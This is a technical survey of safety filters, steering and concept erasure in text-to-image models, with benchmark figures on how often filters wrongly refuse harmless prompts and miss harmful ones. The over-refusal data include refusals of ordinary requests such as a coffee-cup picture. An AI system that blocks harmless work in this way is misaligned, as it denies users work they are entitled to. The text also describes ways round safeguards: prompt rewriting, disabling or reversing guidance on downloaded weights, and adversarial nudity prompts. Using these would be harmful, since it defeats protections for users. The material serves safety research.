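*OVERT* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed public comparison of both errors, refusing harmless prompts and accepting harmful ones. It contains 4,600 harmless prompts that look harmful and 1,785 harmful ones. One harmless prompt is for a scene from a stage production of Macbeth with a bloody dagger. The matching harmful prompt is for a photograph of a crime scene, with the dagger lying beside a body.

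The researchers started from WildGuardMix, a collection of prompts for testing language models, and took harmless questions that cautious chatbots tend to refuse. GPT-4o sorted these into nine categories, and Gemini 2.0 Flash turned them into image requests and added variations. The questions about violence were too mild and those about discrimination too odd, so Gemini wrote new prompts for those two categories. It then labelled each prompt as harmless or harmful, and the researchers discarded the harmful ones. Two of the researchers checked 100 prompts in each category and agreed with at least 92% of Gemini's "harmless" labels in every one.

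Many of the remaining prompts were too innocent to provoke a refusal, so the researchers submitted each one eight times to Chameleon-7B, a model from Meta. They kept a prompt only if Chameleon refused often enough, which meant at least once for sexual content and all eight times for illegal activities. Gemini produced the harmful set by changing harmless prompts as little as possible to make them harmful. In a sample of 200 of the resulting prompts, the researchers judged 4.5% to be harmless.

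Cheng and colleagues tested five systems on about 200 harmless and 200 harmful prompts per category. For DALL-E 3 on the web, which they checked by hand, they used 100 of each. They counted an error message, a written refusal or a black image as a refusal. They ran FLUX1.1-Pro at its lowest safety tolerance, which is its strictest setting. Each cell below gives the percentage of harmless prompts that the system refused, then the percentage of harmful ones.

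| Category | Imagen 3 | DALL-E 3 (API) | DALL-E 3 (web) | FLUX1.1-Pro | Stable Diffusion 3.5 with checker |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Privacy (individuals) | 36.0 / 58.5 | 7.5 / 55.0 | 88.0 / 93.0 | 14.5 / 10.0 | 0.0 / 0.0 |
| Privacy (organisations) | 17.5 / 33.3 | 22.0 / 76.8 | 91.0 / 94.0 | 3.0 / 5.1 | 0.5 / 0.5 |
| Copyright | 9.5 / 14.5 | 5.5 / 34.5 | 47.0 / 72.0 | 3.0 / 11.5 | 0.5 / 0.0 |
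| Discrimination | 13.0 / 23.2 | 11.0 / 16.0 | 28.0 / 60.0 | 34.5 / 58.8 | 0.0 / 1.0 |
| Self-harm | 18.0 / 54.0 | 9.0 / 74.2 | 10.0 / 57.0 | 35.0 / 92.4 | 4.0 / 6.1 |
| Sexual content | 68.0 / 100.0 | 34.0 / 98.5 | 36.5 / 100.0 | 62.0 / 99.5 | 7.5 / 16.5 |
| Illegal activities | 48.0 / 58.9 | 42.5 / 48.7 | 74.0 / 67.0 | 72.5 / 58.4 | 1.5 / 0.0 |
| Unethical or unsafe actions | 19.5 / 34.7 | 20.0 / 57.8 | 57.0 / 75.0 | 12.5 / 58.3 | 2.5 / 1.5 |
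| Violence | 32.5 / 60.0 | 15.0 / 53.5 | 34.0 / 69.0 | 86.5 / 97.0 | 1.5 / 1.5 |
| Average | 29.1 / 48.6 | 18.5 / 57.2 | 51.7 / 76.3 | 35.9 / 54.6 | 2.0 / 3.0 |

Systems that were safer on the harmful prompts also tended to refuse more of the harmless ones. Cheng and colleagues report a rank correlation of 0.898 between the two measures, where 1 would mean that both put the systems in the same order. They counted a response to a harmful prompt as safe if the system refused, or if at least two of three vision-language models judged the resulting image harmless.

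The trade-off between safety and over-refusal is strong, but a system can do well on both. Across the five systems' overall averages, the rank correlation between the two is only 0.7, mainly because the DALL-E 3 API had the second-best safety and the second-lowest over-refusal. It refused harmful prompts 39 percentage points more often than harmless ones, compared with 25 points for DALL-E 3 on the web, about 19 for Imagen 3 and FLUX1.1-Pro, and 1 for Stable Diffusion. Moving a filter's threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other, while a more accurate filter can reduce both.

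The safety scores are less reliable than the refusal rates because they depend on what the judging models are given. The judges rated 19.5% of Stable Diffusion's responses to harmful prompts as safe when given both the prompt and the image, but 70.7% when given only the image.

### How the type of filter shapes its errors

The researchers could not inspect the commercial filters, so they partly inferred how the filters work from the companies' documents and the pattern of refusals. They describe FLUX1.1-Pro as relying on a check of the finished image, which fits its results. It refused nearly all the harmful violent prompts and 86.5% of the harmless ones, since stage blood looks much like real blood. But it refused few harmful privacy prompts, because a picture of a document rarely shows whether its contents are private.

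The DALL-E 3 API, which also screens the text with a language model, did much better than FLUX1.1-Pro on privacy and copyright. The web version uses the same image model but refused almost three times as many harmless prompts. Cheng and colleagues suspect that OpenAI applied stricter rules there because the audience was broader. Imagen 3, which also has text and image filters, fell between FLUX1.1-Pro and the DALL-E 3 API in several categories. Stable Diffusion's checker stopped only 16.5% of the harmful sexual prompts, even though sexual content is its main target.

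In the illegal-activities category, FLUX1.1-Pro and DALL-E 3 on the web refused harmless prompts more often than their harmful twins. In one pair, a prompt for a video game scene in which the player plans heroin-smuggling routes was refused, while a prompt for a realistic scene of people charting such routes in a warehouse was accepted. Cheng and colleagues see this as a sign of serious flaws in the filters. The design of the test probably contributed too. Harmless prompts entered this category only if Chameleon refused them eight times out of eight, which favoured the most alarming wording, and the harmful twins were not selected this way. An image filter would also have little reason to block a picture of people around a map. With only 100 prompts in each set, the 7-point difference for DALL-E 3 on the web could be due to chance.

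### Rewriting harmless prompts

Since a refusal often depends on wording, Cheng and colleagues tested whether rewriting prompts could prevent it. They asked Gemini 2.0 Flash to rephrase harmless prompts from two categories without changing their meaning. People then judged whether the rewritten prompts still meant the same thing.

| Category | Meaning kept | Refusals by Imagen 3 | Refusals by DALL-E 3 (web) | Refusals by FLUX1.1-Pro |
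| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sexual content | 66.2% | 68.0% → 50.5% | 36.5% → 7.0% | 62.0% → 41.9% |
| Illegal activities | 44.0% | 48.0% → 2.0% | 74.0% → 3.0% | 72.5% → 46.0% |

When Gemini rewrote prompts, it sometimes added a safe context, such as an educational purpose, which usually preserved the meaning. At other times it replaced the sensitive word, which often changed the meaning. Refusals fell most in the category where most rewritten prompts had lost their original meaning, so part of the apparent improvement comes from asking for a different picture. For example, an image of something vaguer would be of little use to a teacher who wants to illustrate a lesson about pornography.

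### What the rates can be used for

OVERT's percentages describe prompts that researchers chose because they were likely to provoke refusals, so the average of 51.7% does not mean that DALL-E 3 refused half of its users' harmless requests. A language model wrote the prompts, and some are requests that a user would be unlikely to type, such as one to show that Buddhists can't walk through walls. Selecting the prompts with Chameleon favours wording that Chameleon tends to flag, which may not affect all filters equally. OpenAI and Google have also released newer image models since then. The benchmark is most useful for comparing systems and for finding the categories in which they perform poorly.

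### Measurements from 2026

Tests of newer image models are more scattered, but they still find both kinds of error. For *IMPLICIT-Bench*, Dai, Liu and colleagues (2026) submitted each of 1,831 short scene descriptions three times. The descriptions left out details such as a person's race or gender; one described a mover helping with a relocation. Google's Nano Banana 2 returned no image for 21.2% of these requests, mostly ones related to race, religion or profession, compared with 0.3% for OpenAI's GPT Image 2. The study was about stereotypes, and its count includes images missing for any reason, but the difference between the models is large. By contrast, Zhu and colleagues found that Nano Banana 2 refused only 3% of requests for the forged records and harmful posters in FVH-Bench.

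GPT Image 2 also refuses some harmless requests. *The GenAI4IDN Benchmark 3.0* (2026), which tests AI tools for designing interactive stories, reports that the model refused to draw a map for an escape from a mental hospital. Earlier messages in a conversation can also cause false refusals. *The Violation State* (2026) tested a chatbot that also makes images, using 30 conversations in which it had already found a policy violation. The chatbot then refused 116 of 120 harmless, unrelated image requests, including a picture of a coffee cup in all 30 conversations. In fresh conversations, it refused none of 40 requests. A benchmark that submits each prompt separately would miss this kind of error.

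OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) gives unusually clear figures for false negatives. From 3,112 prompts designed to break the rules, the model produced 685 forbidden images. The image check caught 598 of them and the prompt check caught another 60, which left 27, or 3.9%. In a mode where the model reasons before drawing, the checks missed 12.5% of the forbidden images, but the model produced far fewer of them. The share of all attempts that ended in an undetected forbidden image was therefore just over 0.8%, practically the same as in the standard mode. Neither this card nor OpenAI's September card for Images 2.5 reports over-refusal, as the company did in 2025, so outsiders can't tell whether the filters achieved their low miss rates by blocking more harmless requests.

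Filters for open models can miss far more. *CuRSE-Bench* (2026) compares ordinary harmful prompts with prompts whose harm is specific to a culture. Averaged over five generators, 96.3% of the culture-specific prompts got past both a prompt filter and an image filter, against about 88% of the ordinary ones. The ordinary prompts more often contained an obvious cue that at least one filter could detect.

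Better classifiers also seem to help. *When Guidance Becomes a Guard* tested seven detectors on 1,600 of OVERT's harmless prompts. With Stable Diffusion 1.4, false-positive rates ranged from 38.4% for a simple text classifier to 5.3% for the paper's own method, which monitors the early denoising steps. The researchers had adapted the trainable detectors on 200 prompts from the same benchmark, so the results are probably better than they would be on other prompts. In a separate test, with every detector set to block 5% of ordinary harmless prompts, the text classifier caught 25% of the unsafe prompts and the new method caught 95%.

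*InGuard* (2026), from Alibaba, reports a similar improvement with checks inside the generation process. Across five open models, these checks interfered with harmless requests 57.5% to 73.5% less than conventional outside filters, with equal or better safety. Alibaba measured this on its own benchmark, which deliberately includes harmless prompts close to the boundary with harmful ones.

### Error and disagreement

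Every error rate in these studies assumes a policy on what should be blocked. OpenAI, for example, counts a refusal as excessive only if the request complied with the company's rules. In March 2025 those rules forbade pictures in the style of a living artist, so refusing an illustrator who asked for one would not have counted as an over-refusal.

*InGuard*'s benchmark forbids pictures of five characters, including Doraemon and Elsa, and allows others, such as Luffy from the manga *One Piece*. Blocking Luffy is an error under that policy, but his publisher might prefer a service that blocks him too. Companies make very different choices about what to block. Hoag, Modas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Intellectual Property Guardrails of Generative Image Models*, sent 1,809 prompts about characters, celebrities and logos to 14 image models in March 2026. Stability AI's hosted models each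 refused about 1%, and Amazon's Titan Image G2 refused about 50%. When a prompt named its subject, two Amazon models and one from Runway refused almost every character and celebrity but hardly any logos, which looks more like a rule than a series of mistakes.

*No Safe Dose* (2026) ran four safety classifiers on the same 7.94 million training images. LlavaGuard flagged 1.21% of them and Llama Guard 3 flagged 12.76%. As with the UnsafeBench scores, differing definitions, rather than errors, may explain part of the gap, but the counts alone can't show how much. Finding out would require choosing a policy and labeling the images by it.

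OVERT's standard rules treat crime in a video game as harmless, so refusing the request for the heroin-smuggling game counts as over-refusal. Cheng and colleagues also wrote alternative rules for providers that worry about children and don't want crime in games, and under those rules the same refusal is correct.

If a classifier mistakes a young adult for a child, everyone can agree that it is wrong, and a more accurate classifier would fix the problem. But if a provider forbids crime in games, even a perfect classifier would block a game designer's request to depict a crime, and only a different policy would change that.

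## Steering a model away from unwanted content during generation

Guidance methods change a picture while it forms, whereas a filter can only allow or block it. They alter the calculation at each denoising step without changing the model's weights, so a prompt for a violent or sexual scene still produces an image, but a tamer one. Most are called training-free because they need no further training. Many build on Safe Latent Diffusion or use it as a baseline.

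### Safe Latent Diffusion

Classifier-free guidance exaggerates the difference between the noise predictions with and without the prompt. Schramowski and colleagues added a third prediction, for a text that describes unwanted content, and subtracted its pull:

$$\hat\epsilon=\epsilon_\varnothing+s\,\bigl[(\epsilon_c-\epsilon_\varnothing)-\gamma\bigr],\qquad \gamma=\mu\,(\epsilon_u-\epsilon_\varnothing)$$

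Here $\epsilon_\varnothing$, $\epsilon_c$ and $\epsilon_u$ are the predictions for an empty prompt, the user's prompt and the unwanted concept, and $s$ is the ordinary guidance scale. The default concept is a list of 20 terms that includes "hate", "nudity", "blood" and "weapons". The safety term $\gamma$ depends on a factor $\mu$, which the software calculates separately for every number in the latent:

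$$\mu=\begin{cases}\min\bigl(1,\;s_u\,|\epsilon_c-\epsilon_u|\bigr)&\text{if }\epsilon_c-\epsilon_u<\lambda\\[2pt]0&\text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The safety term applies where the prompt's prediction is lower than the concept's, or higher by less than the threshold $\lambda$, so a higher threshold affects more of the image. The strength $s_u$ multiplies the gap between the two predictions, up to a limit of 1. The published formula has "max" instead of "min", but the accompanying text describes an upper limit. Recommended strengths are so high that even a tiny gap usually brings the product to the limit.

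Two more settings control timing. During a warm-up period, the software calculates the safety term but doesn't apply it. The early steps determine the composition, so a longer warm-up preserves more of the original layout. Momentum, which also builds up during the warm-up, adds a running average of earlier corrections. This strengthens the correction wherever the image keeps moving towards the unwanted concept.

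The prompt "a woman bathing in a river, oil painting" could produce a nude or a clothed figure. Suppose that at step 20, after the warm-up, the network predicts 0.2 without the prompt and 0.3 with it at three points in the latent. Ordinary guidance with a scale of 7.5 gives 0.95 at all three. The table shows the result with three of the method's four presets, ignoring momentum.

| Point | Prediction for the unwanted concept | Weak | Medium | Max |
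| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0.320 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| B | 0.295 | 0.95 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| C | 0.250 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.58 |

At point A, the prompt's prediction is 0.02 below the concept's, so all three presets change it. In Medium, multiplying the gap by a strength of 1,000 gives 20, which the limit reduces to 1. The safety term is then 0.32 − 0.2 = 0.12, slightly more than the prompt's pull of 0.1, and the final estimate is 0.2 + 7.5 × (0.1 − 0.12) = 0.05. At point B, the prompt's prediction is 0.005 above the concept's, so Medium, with a threshold of 0.01, changes it, but Weak, with a threshold of 0, does not. Only Max, with a threshold of 1, changes point C.

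The test for switching on is crude because it depends on the sign of the predictions. If every prediction at point A were negative instead of positive, the difference would be +0.02 and Medium would do nothing, even though the prompt would pull towards the concept just as strongly.

### What stronger presets gain and cost

The presets let an operator choose how strict to be without retraining. In Diffusers, the software passes the preset with each prompt, so a website could use Weak for one account and Max for another. According to Hugging Face's *Safe Stable Diffusion* documentation, developers can also edit the list of unwanted terms.

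Schramowski and colleagues measured safety by inappropriate probability on I2P and fidelity by Fréchet inception distance (FID) on everyday captions. FID compares the overall statistics of generated images with those of a reference set, and a lower score is better.

| | No guidance | Weak | Medium | Strong | Max |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Warm-up steps | – | 15 | 10 | 7 | 0 |
| Strength | – | 200 | 1,000 | 2,000 | 5,000 |
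| Threshold | – | 0 | 0.01 | 0.025 | 1 |
| Inappropriate probability | 0.39 | 0.29 | 0.19 | 0.13 | 0.09 |
| FID | 14.43 | 15.81 | 16.90 | 18.28 | 18.76 |

The Max preset's 0.09 is about what the detectors' false alarms alone would produce. Guidance also reduced nudity in images generated from harmless prompts. In the test with country names, the Strong preset reduced the average share of explicit nudes from 35% to about 9%, with Japan at 12%.

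FID rose with each stricter preset. People noticed less of a difference. For each preset, about 63% of ratings judged the guided image at least as good as the original, counting ties. The changes to sensitive images are much larger. The Weak preset can remove superficial blood but may leave a nude oil painting unchanged. Medium tends to put a nude figure in a bikini, while Strong and Max add more clothing, such as a dress.

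### Editing the prompt's vectors

Yoon, Yu and colleagues (2024) moved most of the intervention to the prompt in *SAFREE*. They wanted a safeguard that could adapt to individual sensitivities, and gave the example of people with post-traumatic stress disorder who may find pictures of skyscrapers distressing.

The user first lists phrases that describe the unwanted concept. The vectors of these phrases define a subspace, which contains every vector that scaling and adding them can produce. SAFREE then leaves out the prompt's tokens one at a time and measures how far the average of the remaining tokens lies from the subspace. If leaving out a token makes this distance more than 1% greater than the average for the other tokens, SAFREE treats that token as a source of unwanted content and replaces its vector $p$ with

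$$p'=P_I\,(I-P_C)\,p$$

The matrix $P_C$ projects a vector onto the unwanted subspace, and $I$ leaves a vector unchanged, so $I-P_C$ removes the unwanted part. $P_I$ then projects the result onto the space formed by the prompt's vectors, which helps keep the prompt coherent.

The more SAFREE changes the prompt, the more denoising steps use the changed version. The number of steps varies only modestly, from about 5 to 9 under the published settings. During those steps, SAFREE also weakens some of the features that control the image's overall structure and colour.

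Yoon and colleagues tested SAFREE on four sets of adversarial prompts designed to get nudity past safeguards. Unmodified Stable Diffusion 1.4 produced nudity for 70–99% of the prompts, depending on the set. The Max preset of Safe Latent Diffusion reduced this range to 48–84%, and SAFREE reduced it to 11–59%. SAFREE also followed everyday captions better than Max did, with a CLIP score of 31.1 compared with 28.5. The unmodified model scored 31.3. Both methods took about 9.8 seconds per image, while models with edited weights took roughly 6.8 seconds.

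SAFREE also works on newer models, though unevenly. On Stable Diffusion 3, it reduced the success rate of one set of adversarial prompts from 53% to 17%, and of another from 65% to 43%.

*Decoupled Safety Control* (2026) attributes such failures to using one fixed description of unwanted content to decide what to avoid, how to detect it, how to correct it and when to stop. This works poorly when harmful and harmless features overlap, as they do in an underwear advertisement. At each step, the paper's add-on checks whether a correction would also damage the parts of the prompt worth keeping. It then applies a full correction, a milder one or none beyond the original safeguard. On a set of 1,000 adversarial prompts, the add-on reduced the attack success rate from 88% to 17% with Safe Latent Diffusion and from 60% to 17% with SAFREE. CLIP scores on everyday captions fell by about 0.6 in both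 cases.

### Correcting only the unsafe region

Kil and colleagues divide a broad concept such as sexual content into narrower families, including naked bodies, sexual acts and suggestive poses. Each family has keywords, example images and a safe alternative, such as "clothed person" for "naked body". Users can edit these collections.

At each denoising step, the software compares the direction of the prompt's pull with that of the broad concept. Once their cosine similarity exceeds a threshold, guidance stays on for the remaining steps. Attention maps for the keywords and example images then show where each family appears, and the software assigns each location to the family that matches best. Finally, it changes the noise estimate in those places:

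$$\hat\epsilon_{\text{safe}}=\hat\epsilon+s_h\sum_f M_f\odot\bigl(d_f^{\text{safe}}-d_f^{\text{harm}}\bigr)$$

Here $M_f$ is the map for family $f$, and $\odot$ multiplies it with the correction point by point. The two $d$ terms are the directions towards the safe alternative and the harmful content, and $s_h$ sets the strength. The direction of the correction comes entirely from text, and the example images only help to find the region where it applies.

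The table gives the percentage of adversarial nudity prompts for which a vision-language model judged the image to be safe or only a partial violation. FID here measures how much images generated from everyday captions differ from the unmodified model's.

| Method | UnlearnDiff | Ring-A-Bell | MMA-Diffusion | P4D | FID |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No guidance | 64.1 | 45.6 | 35.9 | 25.2 | – |
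| Safe Latent Diffusion, Weak | 66.2 | 21.5 | 26.4 | 25.2 | 11.09 |
| Safe Latent Diffusion, Medium | 78.9 | 35.4 | 32.4 | 32.5 | 12.26 |
| Safe Latent Diffusion, Max | 87.3 | 57.0 | 49.0 | 67.5 | 18.46 |
| SAFREE | 87.3 | 83.5 | 75.4 | 70.9 | 8.96 |
| Example-based guidance | 97.2 | 96.2 | 84.2 | 97.4 | 6.31 |

On two of the four sets, the Weak and Medium presets did worse than no guidance, so a mild preset does not reliably stop someone determined to produce nudity. Example-based guidance had the best safety results and changed ordinary images least. However, Kil and colleagues developed the evaluation procedure together with the method, and the evaluator makes mistakes.

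Example-based guidance was less successful across a wider range of harms. On seven I2P categories, with 60 prompts each, it averaged 73.6%, compared with 54.5% for SAFREE and 35.0% for the unmodified model. It reached only 46.7% on illegal activity. Its average fell to 65.0% without the example images and to 67.6% when the families were merged into one broad concept, so the images and the separate families both help. When the researchers suppressed all seven categories at once, as an operator whose policy covers more than nudity might need to, the method still averaged 73.1%, while SAFREE fell to 41.9%.

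The extra predictions make each image take about 5.3 times as long to generate as without guidance. Reducing the number of denoising steps from 50 to 10 removes much of the added time, and at 10 steps the method still matched or beat the other training-free methods running at 50.

### Retrieval and blurring

Disciplined Diffusion, by Zhang and colleagues, combines the nearest-neighbour prompt classifier described earlier with local editing. A small network computes a safety score from the prompt's distances to the 11 nearest examples in each group. Both this network and the one that transforms the text vectors need training, so the method is not strictly training-free.

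If the score is too low, the system generates a provisional image that the user never sees. It divides the image's latent into patches, adds noise to one patch at a time and decodes the result. If adding noise to a patch makes the image less similar to the retrieved harmful examples, that patch probably contains the unwanted content. The system blurs the patches that reduce the similarity most when noised and returns the rest of the image unchanged. Most of this happens after denoising, so the method falls between guidance and an image filter.

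On four sets of sexual prompts, Disciplined Diffusion removed 96.7% to 99.7% of the exposed body parts that NudeNet detected in the unmodified model's images, while the Max preset of Safe Latent Diffusion removed 74% to 83%. These figures need caution because the paper reports 99.5% removal on one set in its main results but 92.8% for the full method on the same set in a test of its components. The paper also describes its sample outputs as unblurred, clothed scenes, which the published procedure could not produce. Stable Diffusion's safety checker still flagged Disciplined Diffusion's images as harmful for 14% to 24% of the adversarial prompts, depending on the set and the threshold.

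### Shared weaknesses

All these methods require someone to describe the unwanted content in advance. *Modular Energy Steering for Safe Text-to-Image Generation with Foundation Models* (2026) removes the need for example images by steering generation with CLIP or a vision-language model, but it still needs a written blacklist. Kil and colleagues acknowledge that each new concept requires new keywords and some calibration. The effect of even a well-written description depends on what the model associates with the words. Schramowski and colleagues warn that what a model associates with inappropriate content may reflect the social groups represented in its training data.

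Guidance can also alter a picture without the user knowing. A blocked request produces an error message or a black image, but a guided request produces an ordinary-looking picture with something missing. Zhang and colleagues consider this an advantage, because attackers use refusals to find a filter's limits. However, honest users also lose that information. A medical educator who asks for an anatomical drawing and receives a figure in a bikini cannot tell whether the safeguard intervened or the model misunderstood the prompt. Benchmarks can miss the mistake too. OVERT would not count this picture as an over-refusal, because the system returned an ordinary image.

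Schramowski and colleagues urge anyone who uses their method to state what it suppresses. The Diffusers version returns the list of unwanted terms with each image, but only to the software that requested it. The list doesn't show whether guidance changed that image. Hugging Face has since deprecated this version and no longer tests it.

Anyone who runs the model can turn the guidance off. According to the *Safe Stable Diffusion Model Card*, the safe version has the same weights as ordinary Stable Diffusion 1.5. In Diffusers, setting the safety strength below 1 disables the protection. A company that hosts the model can stop users from changing this setting, but it can't stop someone who has downloaded a copy. That person could even reverse the guidance. Schramowski and colleagues point out that this could produce a model that generates mainly inappropriate images.

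## Removing concepts from a model's weights

Concept erasure changes a model's weights so that the model no longer draws a chosen thing, such as nudity or one artist's style. Unlike guidance, it leaves no setting for someone who downloads the model to switch off. Erasure also takes much less computation than retraining on cleaner data. *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues, 2023) reports that training Stable Diffusion 2.0 on filtered images took 150,000 hours of graphics-processor time. On the I2P prompts, version 2.0 still produced 417 images with exposed body parts, compared with 796 for version 1.4.

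### Erased Stable Diffusion

Their method, Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD), needs only the name of the unwanted concept and no training images. It uses two copies of the model, one frozen and one that learns. The learning copy partly denoises an image with the concept's name as the prompt. The frozen copy then predicts the noise in that half-finished image twice, once with the name and once with an empty prompt. Training moves the learning copy's prediction towards a target built from those two predictions:

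$$\epsilon_\theta(z_t,c)\;\leftarrow\;\epsilon_{\theta^*}(z_t,\varnothing)-\eta\,\bigl[\epsilon_{\theta^*}(z_t,c)-\epsilon_{\theta^*}(z_t,\varnothing)\bigr]$$

Here $\theta$ denotes the weights that change, $\theta^*$ the frozen weights, $c$ the concept's name and $\varnothing$ the empty prompt, while $\eta$ sets the strength. The bracketed term is the direction that classifier-free guidance normally uses to steer towards a prompt, and the minus sign reverses it.

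Suppose that at one point in the latent the frozen copy predicts 0.2 with the empty prompt and 0.3 with "nudity". With a strength of 1, the target is 0.2 − (0.3 − 0.2) = 0.1. Guidance then amplifies the change during image generation. If the edited model still predicts 0.2 for the empty prompt, a guidance scale of 7.5 gives 0.2 + 7.5 × (0.1 − 0.2) = −0.55, so a request for nudity pushes the image away from nudity. The original model would have given 0.2 + 7.5 × (0.3 − 0.2) = 0.95.

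The result depends on which layers the training changes. ESD-x changes only the cross-attention layers, through which the prompt influences the image, so it mainly affects prompts that name the concept. Gandikota and colleagues recommend it for artists' styles. ESD-u changes all the other layers of the denoising network and weakens the concept even when the prompt doesn't mention it. This makes it suitable for removing nudity, which many I2P prompts produce without asking for it, but too broad for removing a style. Erasing Van Gogh's style with ESD-u also removed some features of other artists' styles.

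With ESD-u at a strength of 1, the number of I2P images with exposed body parts fell from 796 to 134. In a test of ESD-x, 13 people saw five real works by an artist and rated, from 1 to 5, how confident they were that another image was by the same person. Unmodified Stable Diffusion's imitations scored 3.21 on average, and the artists' own works only 3.85. After erasure, the imitations scored 1.12. Safe Latent Diffusion, with the artist's name as the unwanted concept, reduced the score to 2.00.

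### Unified Concept Editing

ESD takes 1,000 training steps for each concept. Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues (2023), in *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models*, replaced the training with a formula that gives the new weights directly, in less than a minute. Their method, UCE, edits only the two cross-attention matrices that turn text vectors into keys and values. The operator lists the concepts to edit, $E$, and the concepts to preserve, $P$. For each matrix, UCE looks for a new version $W$ that minimises

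$$\sum_{c_i\in E}\lVert Wc_i-v_i^*\rVert_2^2+\sum_{c_j\in P}\lVert Wc_j-W^{\text{old}}c_j\rVert_2^2$$

The first sum pulls each edited concept $c_i$ towards a chosen output $v_i^*$. The second keeps the outputs for preserved concepts where they were. To erase an artist, the operator sets $v_i^*$ to the old output for a general word such as "art". For nudity, it is the old output for an empty prompt. Because the errors are squared, the problem has an exact solution:

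$$W=\Bigl(\sum_{c_i\in E}v_i^*c_i^{\top}+\sum_{c_j\in P}W^{\text{old}}c_jc_j^{\top}\Bigr)\Bigl(\sum_{c_i\in E}c_ic_i^{\top}+\sum_{c_j\in P}c_jc_j^{\top}\Bigr)^{-1}$$

Suppose that text vectors have only two numbers, the first for bare skin and the second for everything else, and that the old matrix leaves vectors unchanged. "Nudity" is (1, 0), the empty prompt is (0, 1) and "anatomical drawing" is (1, 1). The operator edits "nudity" to produce (0, 1) and preserves the empty prompt. The second bracket is then the identity matrix, which changes nothing, so the first bracket gives the answer:

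$$W=\begin{bmatrix}0&0\\1&0\end{bmatrix}+\begin{bmatrix}0&0\\0&1\end{bmatrix}=\begin{bmatrix}0&0\\1&1\end{bmatrix}$$

"Nudity" now produces (0, 1), as intended. But "anatomical drawing" produces (0, 2) and has lost its bare skin as well, because nobody put it on the list. If the operator adds it to the preserved concepts, the formula gives

$$W=\begin{bmatrix}1&1\\2&2\end{bmatrix}\begin{bmatrix}2&1\\1&2\end{bmatrix}^{-1}=\frac13\begin{bmatrix}1&1\\2&2\end{bmatrix}$$

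The result is a compromise in which the drawing keeps two thirds of its bare skin, "nudity" keeps one third of its own, and the empty prompt gains one third. Two numbers are too few to meet all three requirements. Real text vectors have hundreds of numbers, so the formula can meet many more requirements at once, but the requirements for closely related concepts still conflict.

Gandikota and colleagues tested how many artists UCE could erase from Stable Diffusion 1.4 while preserving the rest of a list of 1,000. With 100 erased, the CLIP score on everyday captions fell only from 31.3 to 30.1. With 500 erased, it fell to 21.1 and FID rose from 14.5 to 72.4, so the model had become worse at generating images in general.

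*MACE* (2024), short for mass concept erasure, combines a formula with training to remove up to 100 concepts. It first edits the cross-attention matrices much as UCE does. For each concept, it then trains a separate LoRA, a small set of extra weights added to the frozen model. As *Erasing More Than Intended?* (2025) explains, each LoRA learns to reduce the model's attention to its concept in the parts of the image where that concept appears. A second formula merges all the LoRAs into one model while limiting interference between them. Training one LoRA per concept takes a lot of compute. *Concept Removal for Frontier Image Generative Models* (2026) also notes that MACE doesn't work on models that produce images as a sequence of tokens, because MACE relies on the denoising schedule.

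### Damage to harmless concepts

Stronger erasure usually does more damage to a model's ability to draw other things. Gandikota and colleagues used ESD-u to remove nudity at three strengths, then checked whether a classifier could still recognise the model's pictures of ten kinds of object, including churches and golf balls.

| Strength $\eta$ | Nudity removed | Fall in object recognition |
| --- | --- | --- |
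| 1 | 83% | 7% |
| 3 | 88% | 14% |
| 10 | 92% | 34% |

The usual quality scores do not always reflect this damage. At a strength of 1, FID on everyday captions was slightly better than the original model's, 13.7 compared with 14.5, although the objects had become harder to recognise.

Erasing an object did more harm. When the researchers used ESD-u to erase the ten kinds of object one at a time, average recognition of the erased kind fell from 78% to 13%, but recognition of the other nine also fell, from 78% to 63%. UCE did better in the same test, where average recognition was 3% for the erased kind and 80% for the other nine.

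That test is fairly easy, because a French horn looks nothing like a church. *CRCE* (2025) criticises ESD for targeting one named concept without considering related ones. Shi and colleagues measured the effect on related concepts by erasing dog breeds from Stable Diffusion 1.4. The table shows how often a classifier still recognised the erased breeds and the remaining ones, with the unedited model at 100% throughout. A good method scores low on the erased breeds and high on the remaining ones.

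| Method | One breed erased: erased / remaining | Ten breeds erased: erased / remaining |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ESD-x | 12.0% / 67.1% | 24.8% / 35.6% |
| ESD-u | 4.0% / 48.0% | 19.2% / 27.2% |
| UCE | 0.0% / 56.7% | 3.6% / 10.2% |
| MACE | 0.0% / 45.6% | 0.4% / 1.5% |
| GLoCE | 28.0% / 73.6% | 78.0% / 78.3% |
| NLCE | 0.0% / 75.9% | 26.8% / 91.9% |

MACE removed all ten breeds almost completely but left the model practically unable to draw any other dog. A method designed for long lists of concepts can therefore fail when those concepts resemble ones the operator wants to keep.

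Most edits affect the entire picture, whereas GLoCE, a method from 2025, suppresses the concept only in the region where it appears. This works well for a picture of two celebrities when only one is meant to be removed. However, GLoCE often failed to remove the target when it was a dog breed.

NLCE (Shi et al., 2026) explicitly protects related concepts. It finds the target's neighbours, such as similar breeds, in a large collection of terms, then weakens the target's directions in the key and value matrices and restores what is needed to generate the neighbours. During generation, it also sets the network's features to zero wherever attention maps still show the target. Anyone who runs the model can switch off this last step, as with guidance. When ten breeds were erased, NLCE preserved the others far better than any other method, although a classifier still recognised over a quarter of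 the images of erased breeds. It scored higher on the remaining breeds after ten erasures than after one, so the two tests probably aren't directly comparable.

"Localised" can also refer to a place in the network. Earlier research traced many visual attributes to the first block of layers in CLIP's text encoder, and a method called Diff-QuickFix edited only that block. *Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via High-Level Representation Misdirection* (Lee, Kim and Hwang, 2026) found that editing only that block damaged unrelated images, because the block holds basic features that many concepts share. Pushing its output for nudity towards random vectors cut nudity on part of I2P from 24.8% to 0.75%, but also cut the CLIP score on everyday captions from 0.310 to 0.187.

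Their own method, HiRM, still changes only the first block, but it sets the training goal at the encoder's last block, where those features have combined into complete meanings. On Stable Diffusion 1.4, the better of its two versions reduced nudity on I2P from 17.8% to 0.7%, while the CLIP score fell only from 0.315 to 0.306. An operator can also move the edited encoder to another model that uses CLIP, but the protection is weaker there. On the newer model Flux, one set of adversarial prompts produced nudity 38% of the time, down from 88%. Flux has a second text encoder that HiRM doesn't change, which probably explains much of the difference.

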